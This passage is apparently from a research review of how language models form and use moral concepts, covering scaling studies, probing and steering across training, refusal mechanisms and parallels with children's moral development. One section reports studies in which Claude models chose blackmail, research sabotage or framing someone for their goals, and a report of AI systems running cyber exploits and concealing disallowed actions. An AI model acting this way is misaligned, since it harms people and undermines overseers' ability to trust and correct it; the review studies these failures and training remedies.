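1. Generate 10,000 dilemmas that vary nine factors: age, gender, social status, physical fitness, species, number of characters, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether they or the passengers die, and whether the car has to swerve.
2. Ask the model which group to spare. Models that reason at length before answering got only the first 5,000 dilemmas.
3. For each factor, estimate how much a change, such as from elderly to young, raises the chance that the model spares someone.
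4. Measure the distance between the model's nine effects, m, and the human average, h:

D = √(Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²)

In an invented example with two factors, the human effects are 0.5 and 0.6 and the model's are 0.2 and 0.2. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so D is 0.5.

Across the 75 configurations, the distance fell with size S as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the distance D by 10^(−0.10) = 0.79, a reduction of about 21 per cent. Halving the distance requires a model 2^(1/0.10) = 2^10, or about a thousand, times larger. In the example, a model ten times larger would be at a distance of 0.40, and one a thousand times larger at 0.25. The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and changing it by that amount in either direction gives a halving factor between about 550 and 2,200. The fitted distance falls by a little over half from the smallest model in the study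 to the largest.

Size accounts for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50). Small models varied more around the trend than large ones. A curve in which distance falls by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in size fitted almost as well (R² = 0.47), so the exact form of the law is uncertain. Takemoto compared four smooth curves but none with a threshold. The results show that a gradual curve describes the data moderately well, but they don't rule out a jump in some families.

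Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, especially small ones. The fitted coefficients imply that it cut the distance by about 30 per cent at 1 billion parameters, 20 per cent at 10 billion and 9 per cent at 100 billion. They also imply that size matters less with extended reasoning, as a tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by about 14 per cent, compared with 24 per cent without it.

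### What the distance leaves out

The study favoured instruction-tuned models because base models often give unusable answers to this kind of prompt. Its trend therefore mixes the effects of pretraining, post-training and the ability to follow a question. Some of the model sizes are outside estimates, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for the models concerned. The 75 configurations include several versions of the same model, and the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so they amount to fewer than 75 independent observations. The analysis accounts for differences between model families, but it can't show the effect of changing only the number of parameters.

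A shorter distance does not necessarily mean better moral judgement, or even different values. A model that answered at random would have nine effects of zero, so its distance would be the length of the human vector, which is 0.78 in the two-factor example. Any model that starts to understand the dilemmas and tends to favour the same choices as most people will move closer. Better reading comprehension could therefore explain part of the trend. Irrelevant wording also affects larger models less. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional language to everyday situations and found that small models changed their ratings more. Negative emotion shifted Llama-3.1-8B's ratings by three points or more in over 20 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.1's ratings usually changed little, if at all.

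The human average is also a questionable standard. It comes mostly from people in Western countries, and two of its nine effects measure how strongly respondents favoured fit people over unfit people and high-status people over low-status people. If respondents had such preferences, a model that ignored status on principle would count as less aligned than one that shared them.

The trend reverses with a different standard. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models the 116 Moral Foundations Vignettes and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average than smaller and earlier ones. They gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority. Kirgis read this trend off a two-dimensional map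 of the ratings and did not fit it against parameter counts, which aren't public for many of the models. Newer models also differ in post-training, so size may not be the cause. Still, the result shows that larger models do not always agree more with people.

### Impartial help and instrumental harm

Both directions appear in a single test. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 assistants to rate nine statements from a psychological scale of utilitarian attitudes, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, the view that we should help everyone equally even when this requires personal sacrifice. Four concern instrumental harm, such as accepting innocent deaths if more people survive overall. To cancel out any preference for particular numbers or positions, the researchers averaged over six versions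 of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and repeated each prompt ten times.

Three pairs of open models allow a comparison by size:

| Models | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 and 70 billion | 5.49 and 4.01 | inconsistent and 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B | 5.58 and 4.21 | 3.22 and 2.11 |
| Yi, 6 and 34 billion | 5.37 and 4.63 | 3.72 and inconsistent |
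| Human respondents | 3.65 | 3.31 |

On impartial beneficence, the larger model of each pair is closer to people. On instrumental harm, only one pair has two usable scores, and its larger model is further from people. Mistral 7B was close to the human average, while Mixtral rejected harm much more firmly. "Inconsistent" means the model's answers to the same statements varied too much for an average to be informative.

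Small models weren't simply agreeing with every statement. Google's Gemma 7B averaged 6.14 on impartial beneficence but 2.42 on instrumental harm. The nine models that answered 90 new statements, written by GPT-4 and checked by three experts, gave similar results. But three pairs are weak evidence for a claim about size, and the human sample had only 282 people.

### Moral explanations at the top of Kohlberg's scale

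Size makes even less difference to how models justify their choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of a man who steals a drug for his dying wife. Three other language models graded the explanations on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal ethical principles.

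The graders put 86 per cent of the explanations at stages 5 and 6, whereas most human adults reason at stage 4. Average scores for the 13 models ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, scored 5.17, higher than a model four times its size. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52, but size group explained 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or telling the model to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

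Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They argue that post-training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that such language reflects in people. As evidence, they cite some models, mostly mid-sized, that gave principled justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage.

The scoring may produce part of the pattern. Post-training rewards talk of rights, dignity and fairness, and Kohlberg's top stages are defined in much the same language, as the team acknowledge. The graders were also post-trained models, and no human graded the explanations. The weakest model already averages 5 on a scale that stops at 6, which leaves little room for improvement. The study also tested no model below 8 billion parameters, and one would expect poor moral explanations only from much smaller models.

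### Why the results are compatible

Two models of different sizes can justify their choices equally well and still choose differently. For example, an 8-billion-parameter assistant and one of 671 billion, the largest size in the Kohlberg study, might both defend saving the larger group by appealing to the equal worth of every life, and a grader might put both at stage 5. Yet across thousands of dilemmas, the smaller model might spare the larger group 60 per cent of the time and the larger model 75 per cent. That difference would affect the Moral Machine distance but not the Kohlberg score. It should be modest, since the fitted law predicts that the larger model's distance is only 36 per cent shorter.

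Whether larger models come closer to people therefore depends on where the human average lies. Small models score far above it on impartial beneficence, so the more moderate scores of larger models are closer to it. On instrumental harm, Mistral 7B was already near the average, and the larger Mistral model's stronger aversion to harm moved it further away. Post-training that discourages harmful answers may account for that aversion, and larger models may learn it more thoroughly. The same mechanism would fit the American survey, where the more capable models gave extra weight to care and fairness at the expense of loyalty.

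Tests of moral self-correction add an instruction, so the result depends on whether the model follows it as well as on the model's moral judgement. A model with 1 billion parameters can fail such a test even though its activations already distinguish kind acts from cruel ones, and one with 3.8 billion can pass because of better post-training. A sudden improvement in a model's moral answers is therefore weak evidence that its representation of morality changed suddenly.

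## When moral representations begin to affect behaviour

Probes detect moral content in OLMo-2 1B within the first 10 billion tokens of training, but they can't show when that content starts to affect the output. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations at a series of checkpoints and see whether the output changes. Nobody appears to have done this for a moral concept in base models. The closest studies steer checkpoints toward emotions or between simple answers. Another study follows moral directions through the training of OLMo 3 7B, then tests what the finished assistant's refusals and moral judgements depend on.

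### What steering can prove

Steering, as in the AmberChat experiment, replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the concept's direction and α sets the size and sign of the push. A simplified model explains why a readable concept may have no effect. Suppose that the later layers turn h into a preference for "wrong" over "right" as the next word by computing u·h, where u is a fixed vector. Steering then changes the preference by

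u·(h + αv) − u·h = α (u·v)

The effect depends on how much v overlaps with u, which isn't used to fit a probe. The made-up betrayal probe had w = (2, −1). If u is (1, 2), then u·w = 2 − 2 = 0, so steering along w does nothing, even though the probe labels both sentences correctly. If further training changes u to (1, −1) but leaves the activations unchanged, then u·w = 3 and steering starts to work, while the probe's accuracy stays the same. Real later layers aren't linear, so this is only approximately true, and only for small pushes.

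A successful intervention proves that the later layers respond to v, but not that they rely on v when the model processes ordinary text, because a strong push can produce activations that no sentence would. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), which steers models along a moral direction, limits this risk by setting the size of the push to a chosen share, such as 10 per cent, of the usual activation size on neutral prompts.

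Successful steering also doesn't prove that v represents only the concept it is named after. Liga and colleagues added their direction for better versus worse conduct three quarters of the way through each model. One step typically raised the model's evaluation of both versions of a pair by 70 to 150 per cent of the gap between them. But it did this in all 14 models for moral pairs, pairs about other norms and purely descriptive pairs. If the team had steered only on moral pairs, the result would have looked like evidence for a moral direction.

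A failed intervention is even harder to interpret, because the researcher may have picked the wrong direction or strength. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), the probe's direction was unusable for steering. Steering with the difference between average activations for competitive and prosocial motives produced specific effects up to a certain strength, but at twice that strength it also changed the score for a third, individualistic motive.

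The gap between reading and steering also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could often recover a term's place in a hierarchy from Qwen3 14B, but the directions it used had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. Two smaller Llama models did fairly well on both tests.

*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) found that steering a Qwen model between rule-based and consequence-based moral reasoning shifted its answers about as much as rewriting the question in those terms. This shows that the steering was of a realistic strength, though the direction used for steering may represent how the question is framed rather than a way of reasoning. Steering also raised the model's accuracy from 61 to 65 per cent.

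### When steering starts to work in pretraining

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, made the first study of steering across a whole training run. They tested six emotions, not moral concepts, on checkpoints of Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. The method has five steps:

1. Take a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and fine-tune it briefly on dialogues, so that it can hold a conversation.
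2. Collect last-token activations for pairs of short scenarios, such as one that would provoke anger and one that would cause another emotion.
3. Subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and take the direction along which these differences vary most as the emotion's vector.
4. Add this vector, multiplied by 40, to the activations in the top ten layers.
5. Have ChatGPT rate the emotion in the output, with the finished assistant's steered answer as the standard for a score of 10.

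Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. The model could express anger before this when a prompt called for it. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Steering toward sadness, surprise and disgust took effect later and more weakly, and the results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

If moral concepts followed the same pattern as emotion concepts, there would be a very long delay between when they can be read from a model and when they can be used to steer it, because OLMo-2 1B passes the transfer test for compositional moral encoding in the first 1 per cent of its training. But several features of the emotion study could make steering appear to emerge later, or more suddenly, than it really does.

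The vector may be poor at early checkpoints. Before training was 48 per cent complete, the anger vector looked like noise at every layer. As in the wellbeing study, a method that looks for the largest variation can miss a concept that a labelled probe would find. She and her colleagues report that using differences between averages can give similar maps of the emotions across layers, but they left a full comparison of the methods to later work.

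The effect also depends on the vector's strength and the number of layers it is added to. In the finished assistant, a happiness vector at strength 40 hardly changed the reply to an insult when the team added it to the last seven layers. It produced an overjoyed reply when added to eleven layers, and repetitive near-nonsense when added to fifteen layers at strength 60. Because the effect increases so steeply, a gradual improvement in the vector could look like a sudden jump. The team also used the same strength at every checkpoint, although activation sizes can change during training.

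The fine-tuning also complicates the comparison between checkpoints, because a late checkpoint may learn more from it than an early one. But it was hard to avoid. Without it, a base checkpoint answered the same insult with an advertisement for a music album. The team also tested steering on only two models, both with about 7 billion parameters.

### Readable but inert in Pythia

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, avoided the fine-tuning and used labelled probes. The study covers six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end. Its tasks are controlled contrasts between answers, again not moral ones. At each checkpoint, Xun fitted a probe, pushed the activations along the probe's direction, and measured the change e in the model's margin for the right answer. The same push along random directions gave a baseline:

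z = (e − average effect of random directions) / spread of random effects

A value between −2 and 2 counts as no effect. The probes were almost perfect from step 1,000 at every model size, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models' own answer scores took much longer to carry the same information. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Steering had no effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made answers worse in four others, all within the first 2,000 steps. It improved answers in only one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would fall outside the range by chance, so the single improvement is weak evidence that steering works.

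This is good evidence that a probe can succeed without giving any control over the model. It can't show when control begins, because the probe gave none even in the finished models. The probe's direction may be a bad choice for steering throughout, as it was in the study of motives. Xun found that stronger pushes didn't help either, so a weak push is a less likely explanation for the failure.

Xun also argues that larger models increasingly leave the information along the probe's direction unused. The evidence is the effect of a fixed-length push divided by the size of the activations along that direction. The activations grew up to 57-fold during training, so this ratio would fall even if the push's effect stayed the same. Xun reports no result for an untrained network, so the near-perfect probes at step 1,000 could be detecting surface differences between prompts.

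Xun found that a widely copied set of Pythia-2.8B checkpoints contained identical weights under different labels, which would make training appear to change nothing. Anyone who repeats this kind of study should first check that the weights differ between checkpoints.

### Moral directions in OLMo 3

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest to tracking both a moral representation and its use. The study took sentences from Moral Stories, the everyday judgements in ETHICS, and a collection of fables. For each source, the moral direction is the difference between average activations for moral and neutral text at layer 16. The three directions span a three-dimensional moral subspace, which Reblitz-Richardson compared across 25 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from early pretraining to the finished assistant.

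At step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens, the subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its final form, an angle of about 30 degrees. By the end of pretraining, the cosine was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then turned the subspace by about 40 degrees, reducing the cosine to 0.757. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning did not turn it further.

Fine-tuning therefore rotated these directions more than all the pretraining after step 1,000 did. The change may not have been specific to morality, because Maruyama and Pace also found that harm directions rotated most at this stage in the same model. Probe accuracy was 100 per cent at every checkpoint, so the moral content remained just as readable.

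That perfect accuracy also means the probe could not measure any further improvement during training. The early cosine is hard to interpret too, because the study gives no value for the untrained network. Averaging activations over all tokens preserves a lot of information about which words occur, so part of the similarity at step 1,000 could come from vocabulary. The result shows that the moral directions settle early, but it is weaker evidence that the model understands morality early in training.

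### What refusals depend on

The study then examines what the finished assistant relies on when it declines a harmful request. It defines a refusal direction as the difference between the assistant's average activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, measured at the last token before the reply. Taking the same difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model gives a possible precursor to this direction.

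The precursor and the later refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. This is above chance, since 95 per cent of comparable random directions scored below 0.070, but far below the moral subspace's 0.757. The precursor also didn't get closer to the later refusal direction across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining. Post-training therefore seems to build most of the refusal mechanism, while the moral directions it could draw on form much earlier. However, the last token before the reply belongs to the chat format, which a base model may have seen little of, so activations there might change more in post-training for reasons unrelated to refusal.

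To find out which information refusals depend on, the author used pairs of closely matched requests, such as help with embezzling an employer's funds and help with managing them honestly. The experiment copies activations from one request into the other and measures how far the model's internal refusal score moves. It then copies only the part that lies along k moral directions:

R(k) = change when copying k directions / change when copying everything

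If copying everything moves the score by 1.0 and copying three directions moves it by 0.27, R(3) is 0.27. The author used 42 pairs to calculate the same ratio for the model's internal moral-judgement score.

| Moral directions copied | Share of judgement effect | Share of refusal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding more moral directions keeps increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stops growing at three directions. A single harm direction accounts for 33 per cent of the refusal effect. The author concludes that OLMo 3's refusals respond to harm but depend little on the wider moral content that affects its judgements. About three quarters of what moves the refusal score lies outside all 16 moral directions.

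Copying values from real requests gives better evidence that the model uses a representation than ordinary steering does, because steering applies an arbitrary push. But the comparison favours the harm direction, which comes from matched requests like those in the test, while the moral directions come from stories and statements. The same moral directions work well in the judgement column, which partly answers this objection. The sample is also small, and the 95 per cent interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The scores are internal, so they don't directly measure what the assistant writes.

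The author treats the causal conclusion as applying only to OLMo 3, and the other models show why:

- **Llama-3.1-8B:** moral directions accounted for 85 per cent of the refusal effect and 79 per cent of the judgement effect, compared with 59 per cent of the refusal effect for harm alone. Its refusals apparently depend on broad moral content.
- **Qwen2.5-7B:** refusals depended on more than harm, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more.
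- **GPT-OSS-20B:** the refusal direction resembled the harm direction more than the rest of the moral subspace, but the author had only this correlation and ran no copying experiment.

The harm direction can also affect moral judgements. Adding it to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reversed 33 per cent of its judgements. It first seemed to reverse 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but it reversed none in a later test that matched the size of the intervention and included a random-direction control.

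The study tested judgement and refusal only in finished assistants, so its results can't show when models first use moral concepts. They do show that a claim about use must specify which behaviour the concepts affect. In OLMo 3, broad moral content affects judgement but has little effect on refusal. For example, the model might judge it wrong to break a promise to a friend but still help a user write a message breaking one.

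### Having a concept and acting on it

A model that behaves badly may lack the relevant moral concept, or it may have the concept but not use it in that situation. It may also use the concept and give something else more weight. A simple formula separates these cases:

preference for the act = a × m + b × g

Here m is the act's moral value as the model represents it, g is how well the act serves the model's goal, and a and b are their weights. Suppose that m is −1 for blackmail, g is 1 and b is 3. With a = 0, the moral value has no effect and the model's preference for blackmail is 3. With a = 1, the preference falls to 2, but the model still chooses blackmail. The model declines only when a exceeds 3. A probe for m would give the same result in all three cases. Steering m could reveal that a isn't zero, but the researcher would need to measure probabilities, because the choice itself may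 not change.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a Claude model acting on its own could gain from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that their plan could count as blackmail, then argued that their goal justified it. If that reasoning reflects why they chose blackmail, these models had the concept of blackmail but gave it too little weight.

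The team at Anthropic then compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better.

| Further training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant declines to misbehave | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
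| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence that moral training can carry over to new situations. In the training examples, the assistant only advises a user who faces a dilemma, but in the test the model has to act. The advice-trained model also did better on a held-out audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit.

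Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. The advice data gives this some support. In the last step of preparing the data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was higher, at 19 per cent. But rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, so better reasons may not explain all of the gain.

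Before teaching a base model to chat, the team also trained it on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The team thinks that because Claude 4's safety training was almost entirely chat, the model fell back on patterns from pretraining in unfamiliar situations, including fiction about dangerous AI. In one test of research sabotage, the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Changing the name presumably doesn't remove the model's concept of wrongdoing, so that concept's influence on behaviour must depend on context.

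Later reports from Anthropic are less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents show that unwanted behaviour persists despite alignment training, but they don't show whether the models lacked a moral concept or failed to act on one. The training experiments also mainly used two of Anthropic's smaller model classes and a limited set of scenarios.

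Neither source shows what successful moral training changes inside a model. It could sharpen the moral representation, increase that representation's influence on the model's choices, or reduce the influence of the competing goal. Repeating the copying experiment before and after the advice training would help distinguish these explanations. If moral directions were just as readable afterwards but had a larger effect on the model's choices, the training would have increased the model's use of moral concepts it already had.

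## Comparison with moral development in children

Children acquire moral concepts over many years, and psychologists have studied the order since the 1930s. If language models acquired them in the same order, one reason could be that some moral concepts are simpler than others for any learner. Another could be that children and models both learn common words first.

The evidence on children comes from experiments on what infants look at or reach for, interviews about right and wrong, and recordings of everyday speech. These methods measure different abilities at different ages, so any timeline that combines them is approximate.

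### Infants and helpers

The best-known infant study, which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007, used a puppet show. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the set-up. A climber tries and fails to get up a steep hill. A helper bumps it up the hill, and a hinderer bumps it down. When the experimenters offered infants the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

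*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) argues for a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants may have liked the helper because they associated it with the bouncing. Hamlin replied with experiments in which the preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which bouncing alone can't explain.

Two replications found no preference for helpers. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone followed detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance. The ManyBabies project then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports the data from 567 infants aged 5 to 10 months. Of those who saw the social version, 49 per cent chose the helper.

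Other versions of the experiment have found a preference for helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) found that infants looked longer at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. The preference became unreliable when a puppet acted out of character once in five times. Woo and colleagues consider the preference for helpers robust even counting the failed replications, but one of the pooled analyses they cite dates from 2018, well before the ManyBabies result.

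Even newborns may distinguish helping from hindering. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed 5-day-old babies animations of two balls on a slope. The babies looked at one ball pushing the other up for an average of 46 seconds, and at one pushing the other down for 30 seconds. They showed no preference when the pushed ball never moved by itself. In a repeat of the experiment, 14 of 18 babies looked longer at the helping. But babies also looked longer at a ball approaching another than at one moving away, a difference with no moral content, and Geraci and colleagues leave open whether infants' earliest responses are moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) suggests one alternative, that infants use helping to infer who cares about whom.

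These results support the weakest of the four claims about representation. A baby who looks longer at helping can distinguish two events, much as a linear probe can distinguish two sentences. Both may rely on a superficial cue, such as a bounce in one of the events or a loaded word in one of the sentences.

### Rules, intentions and stages

To study children who can talk, Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana developed the test of asking whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. In Smetana's 1981 study, children between about two and a half and five already judged hitting or stealing more serious than breaking nursery rules, and were more likely to say that hitting or stealing would be wrong even without a rule. The distinction between moral and conventional rules is less clear-cut in some cultures. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues found that many people in Brazil and the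 United States condemned harmless but disgusting acts as if they were moral violations.

Younger children seem to give intentions less weight than older children do when judging an act. In the 1930s Jean Piaget told children about one boy who accidentally breaks fifteen cups and another who breaks one cup while sneaking jam. Younger children often said the first boy was naughtier because he did more damage. In later research, most of the shift from judging by outcomes to judging by intentions occurs between ages four and eight. Yet some studies report that infants under one prefer characters with good intentions, so the later shift may be in how much weight children give intentions rather than in whether they notice them.

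Lawrence Kohlberg proposed the most famous sequence of moral development. He gave boys moral dilemmas and graded their reasons on six stages, grouped into three levels. At the first level, people reason about avoiding punishment and serving their own interests; at the second, about seeking approval and upholding the law; and at the third, about a social contract or universal principles. He and his colleagues followed some of the boys for 20 years and found that the boys moved up through the stages in order and almost never skipped one.

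Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg had studied only boys and that his scoring undervalued reasoning about care, though later reviews found little difference between the sexes. Cross-cultural studies found the highest stages rare or absent in many traditional societies. Turiel's results conflict with Kohlberg's account of the lowest stages, because a three-year-old who thinks hitting is wrong even when a teacher permits it isn't just avoiding punishment. Haidt argued that people usually make moral judgments by intuition and find reasons afterwards.

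There is no evidence so far that language models go through the sequence of moral stages Kohlberg described in children. Their moral explanations score near the top of his scale, but researchers have graded only finished assistants, so nobody knows how models would score during training.

### Moral words in children's speech

The study most relevant to language models, *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024), analysed about a million utterances from CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations. Children aged 1 to 6 produced about 385,000 of them and their caretakers about 626,000.

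A child who says "fair" may mean a fairground, so the team had to separate moral uses of words from others:

1. They searched for about 2,000 English words from a dictionary of moral foundations. About 31,000 distinct utterances contained at least one.
2. A language model turned each of these utterances into a vector, and a clustering program grouped similar ones. "Is that fair enough?" and "Did you like the fair?" would fall into different groups.
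3. About 250 adults judged a sample of 1,371 utterances, deciding whether each had a moral context and which foundation it expressed. An utterance counted as moral if at least 75 per cent of its judges said so. Between 50 and 75 per cent, it counted only if the judges' choice of foundation matched the dictionary's.
4. Each remaining utterance received the majority label among its cluster and its two most similar utterances in the sample.

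Words for care and harm made up more than 95 per cent of children's moral language at age 1 and remained the largest group throughout.

| Foundation | Share of children's moral language | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | over 95% at age 1 | help, hurt |
| Fairness/cheating | over 10% by age 6 | fair, lying |
| Authority/subversion | 5% by age 5 | police, punish |
| Loyalty/betrayal | no more than 2% by age 6 | together, enemy |
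| Purity | about 0.8% by age 6 | praying, church |

Ramezani and colleagues conclude that care emerges first, followed by fairness, religious purity, authority, loyalty and finally moral disgust. Care and fairness, the individualizing foundations, therefore come before the binding ones. *The emergence of moral foundations in child language development*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that this pattern held across children's gender, race and social class.

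"Emerge" is a slightly misleading word. Two-year-olds already say "police", "punish" and "belong", but the team doesn't count these words as established because children say them less often than the average moral word. That average consists mostly of care words such as "help". The ranking therefore reflects how often children talk about each foundation more than when they first do so. Many of the care utterances may also be requests, and a one-year-old who says "help me" needn't have any view about whether helping is good.

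Where disgust falls in the order depends on whether remarks about physical dirt count as moral. Children say "dirty" so often that mentions of purity and degradation together outnumber mentions of fairness from an early age. The adult judges counted such remarks as moral, but the team excluded physical dirt when it placed moral disgust last.

Caretakers talk about a similar mix of moral foundations, but they mention fairness and degradation more than children do, and cheating less. Children say "It's not fair" more often than the positive form. The study has no category for consent, and it counts a child's remark that someone "gave you permission" under authority. It tracks claims to property, such as "mine", which are most common at age 2, although their moral uses peak at age 3. Words of obligation such as "should" and "must" gradually become more common.

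### Predicting adult judgements from children's talk

Ramezani and colleagues also tested whether logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, could learn from these conversations to classify moral statements by adults. They represented each utterance by the average of its word vectors. Some versions used vectors already trained on large collections of adult text, and others used vectors trained only on CHILDES. The table gives results for the classifiers that learned from children's utterances with word2vec, one of the study's two methods for making word vectors.

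| Test set | Task | Chance | Adult-text vectors | CHILDES vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | moral or not | 50% | 63.4% | 53.5% |
| Everyday social norms | moral or not | 50% | 58.5% | 52.1% |
| Reddit comments | moral or not | 50% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
| Tweets | which of ten categories | 10% | 30.1% | 13.1% |
| Everyday social norms | which of ten categories | 10% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Reddit comments | which of five foundations | 20% | 27.7% | 25.3% |

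The ten categories are the virtue and vice of each foundation. The team concludes that children's conversations contain enough moral information to generalize to new situations. The results with adult-text vectors give this some support, because classifiers trained on random utterances did no better than chance on the tweets and social norms. But those vectors already contain information from adults' writing about betrayal or theft, so the children's utterances only had to supply examples of each label.

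With vectors from child and caretaker speech alone, the classifiers barely beat chance. Even the 25.3 per cent on Reddit is no real gain over the 25.0 per cent scored by the matching classifier trained on random utterances. Averaging the vectors also discards word order, so "the boy hurt the dog" and "the dog hurt the boy" get the same vector. The experiment therefore tests moral vocabulary and can't show that moral meaning is encoded compositionally.

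### Learning order for words and grammar

Researchers have compared children and models much more directly on ordinary language. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) took 611 words from a checklist that parents use to report what their children say. They trained four models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and tracked how well each model predicted each word. They counted a word as learned by a model once its performance on that word was halfway between random guessing and its best, and as learned by children once half of them said it.

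| Kind of word | Children learn it | Models learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | slightly earlier | much earlier |
| Concrete | earlier | no difference |
| Long | later | earlier |
| Found in long sentences | later | later, in three of four models |
| Noun, compared with verb | earlier | later, in the two left-to-right models |

Word frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when models learned words, but only 1 per cent in children. Part of the gap comes from words like "the", which children hear constantly but say late. All five factors together explained only 43 per cent of the variation in children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026), a newer study of small models, likewise finds that the order in which a model learns words doesn't improve predictions of children's order beyond what frequency, concreteness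 and word class provide.

Children also get better at learning words as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted the vocabularies of 1,841 children with a model in which

odds of saying a word ∝ t^κ

where t is the child's age and κ measures acceleration. If every exposure to a word counted equally, κ would be 1. The estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3. A comparable measure for GPT-2 models trained on speech to children was about 1.

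This matters for frequency thresholds. Suppose a word's difficulty depended only on its frequency, and children learned one word at age 2. With κ = 1, a word ten times rarer would take ten times as long, so they would learn it at age 20. With κ = 10, it would take 10^(1/10) = 1.26 times as long, so they would learn it at about two and a half. A tenfold difference in frequency therefore means a tenfold difference in learning time for models but a much smaller one for children, which leaves more room for concreteness or interest to change the order in which children learn words.

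Models resemble children more closely in how they learn grammar. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and compared them with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children learned simple sentences first, then questions such as "What did the boy see?", then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". In 46 of the 48 models, subject-verb agreement became reliable in these constructions in the same order.

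The number of models makes the match with children look stronger than it is. All 48 had the same design and training text, so they mostly confirm one order many times. With only three items, that order would match the children's by chance one time in six. The models also failed at relative clauses when a nearby noun suggested the wrong verb form, so they had learned a shortcut rather than the grammar. Evanson and colleagues add that simple sentences are also more common, and their experiment can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequency.

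The order of learning also depends on the training text. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) reports that models trained on speech to children learn verb meanings well before syntax, while in models trained on written text the two develop more closely together.

### Where the moral orders agree

In Reblitz-Richardson's probes of OLMo-2 1B, authority came first, then care and fairness together, then loyalty, though the gaps are within sampling noise. In children's speech, the order is care, fairness, authority, then loyalty. This order leaves out sanctity because of the problem with dirt.

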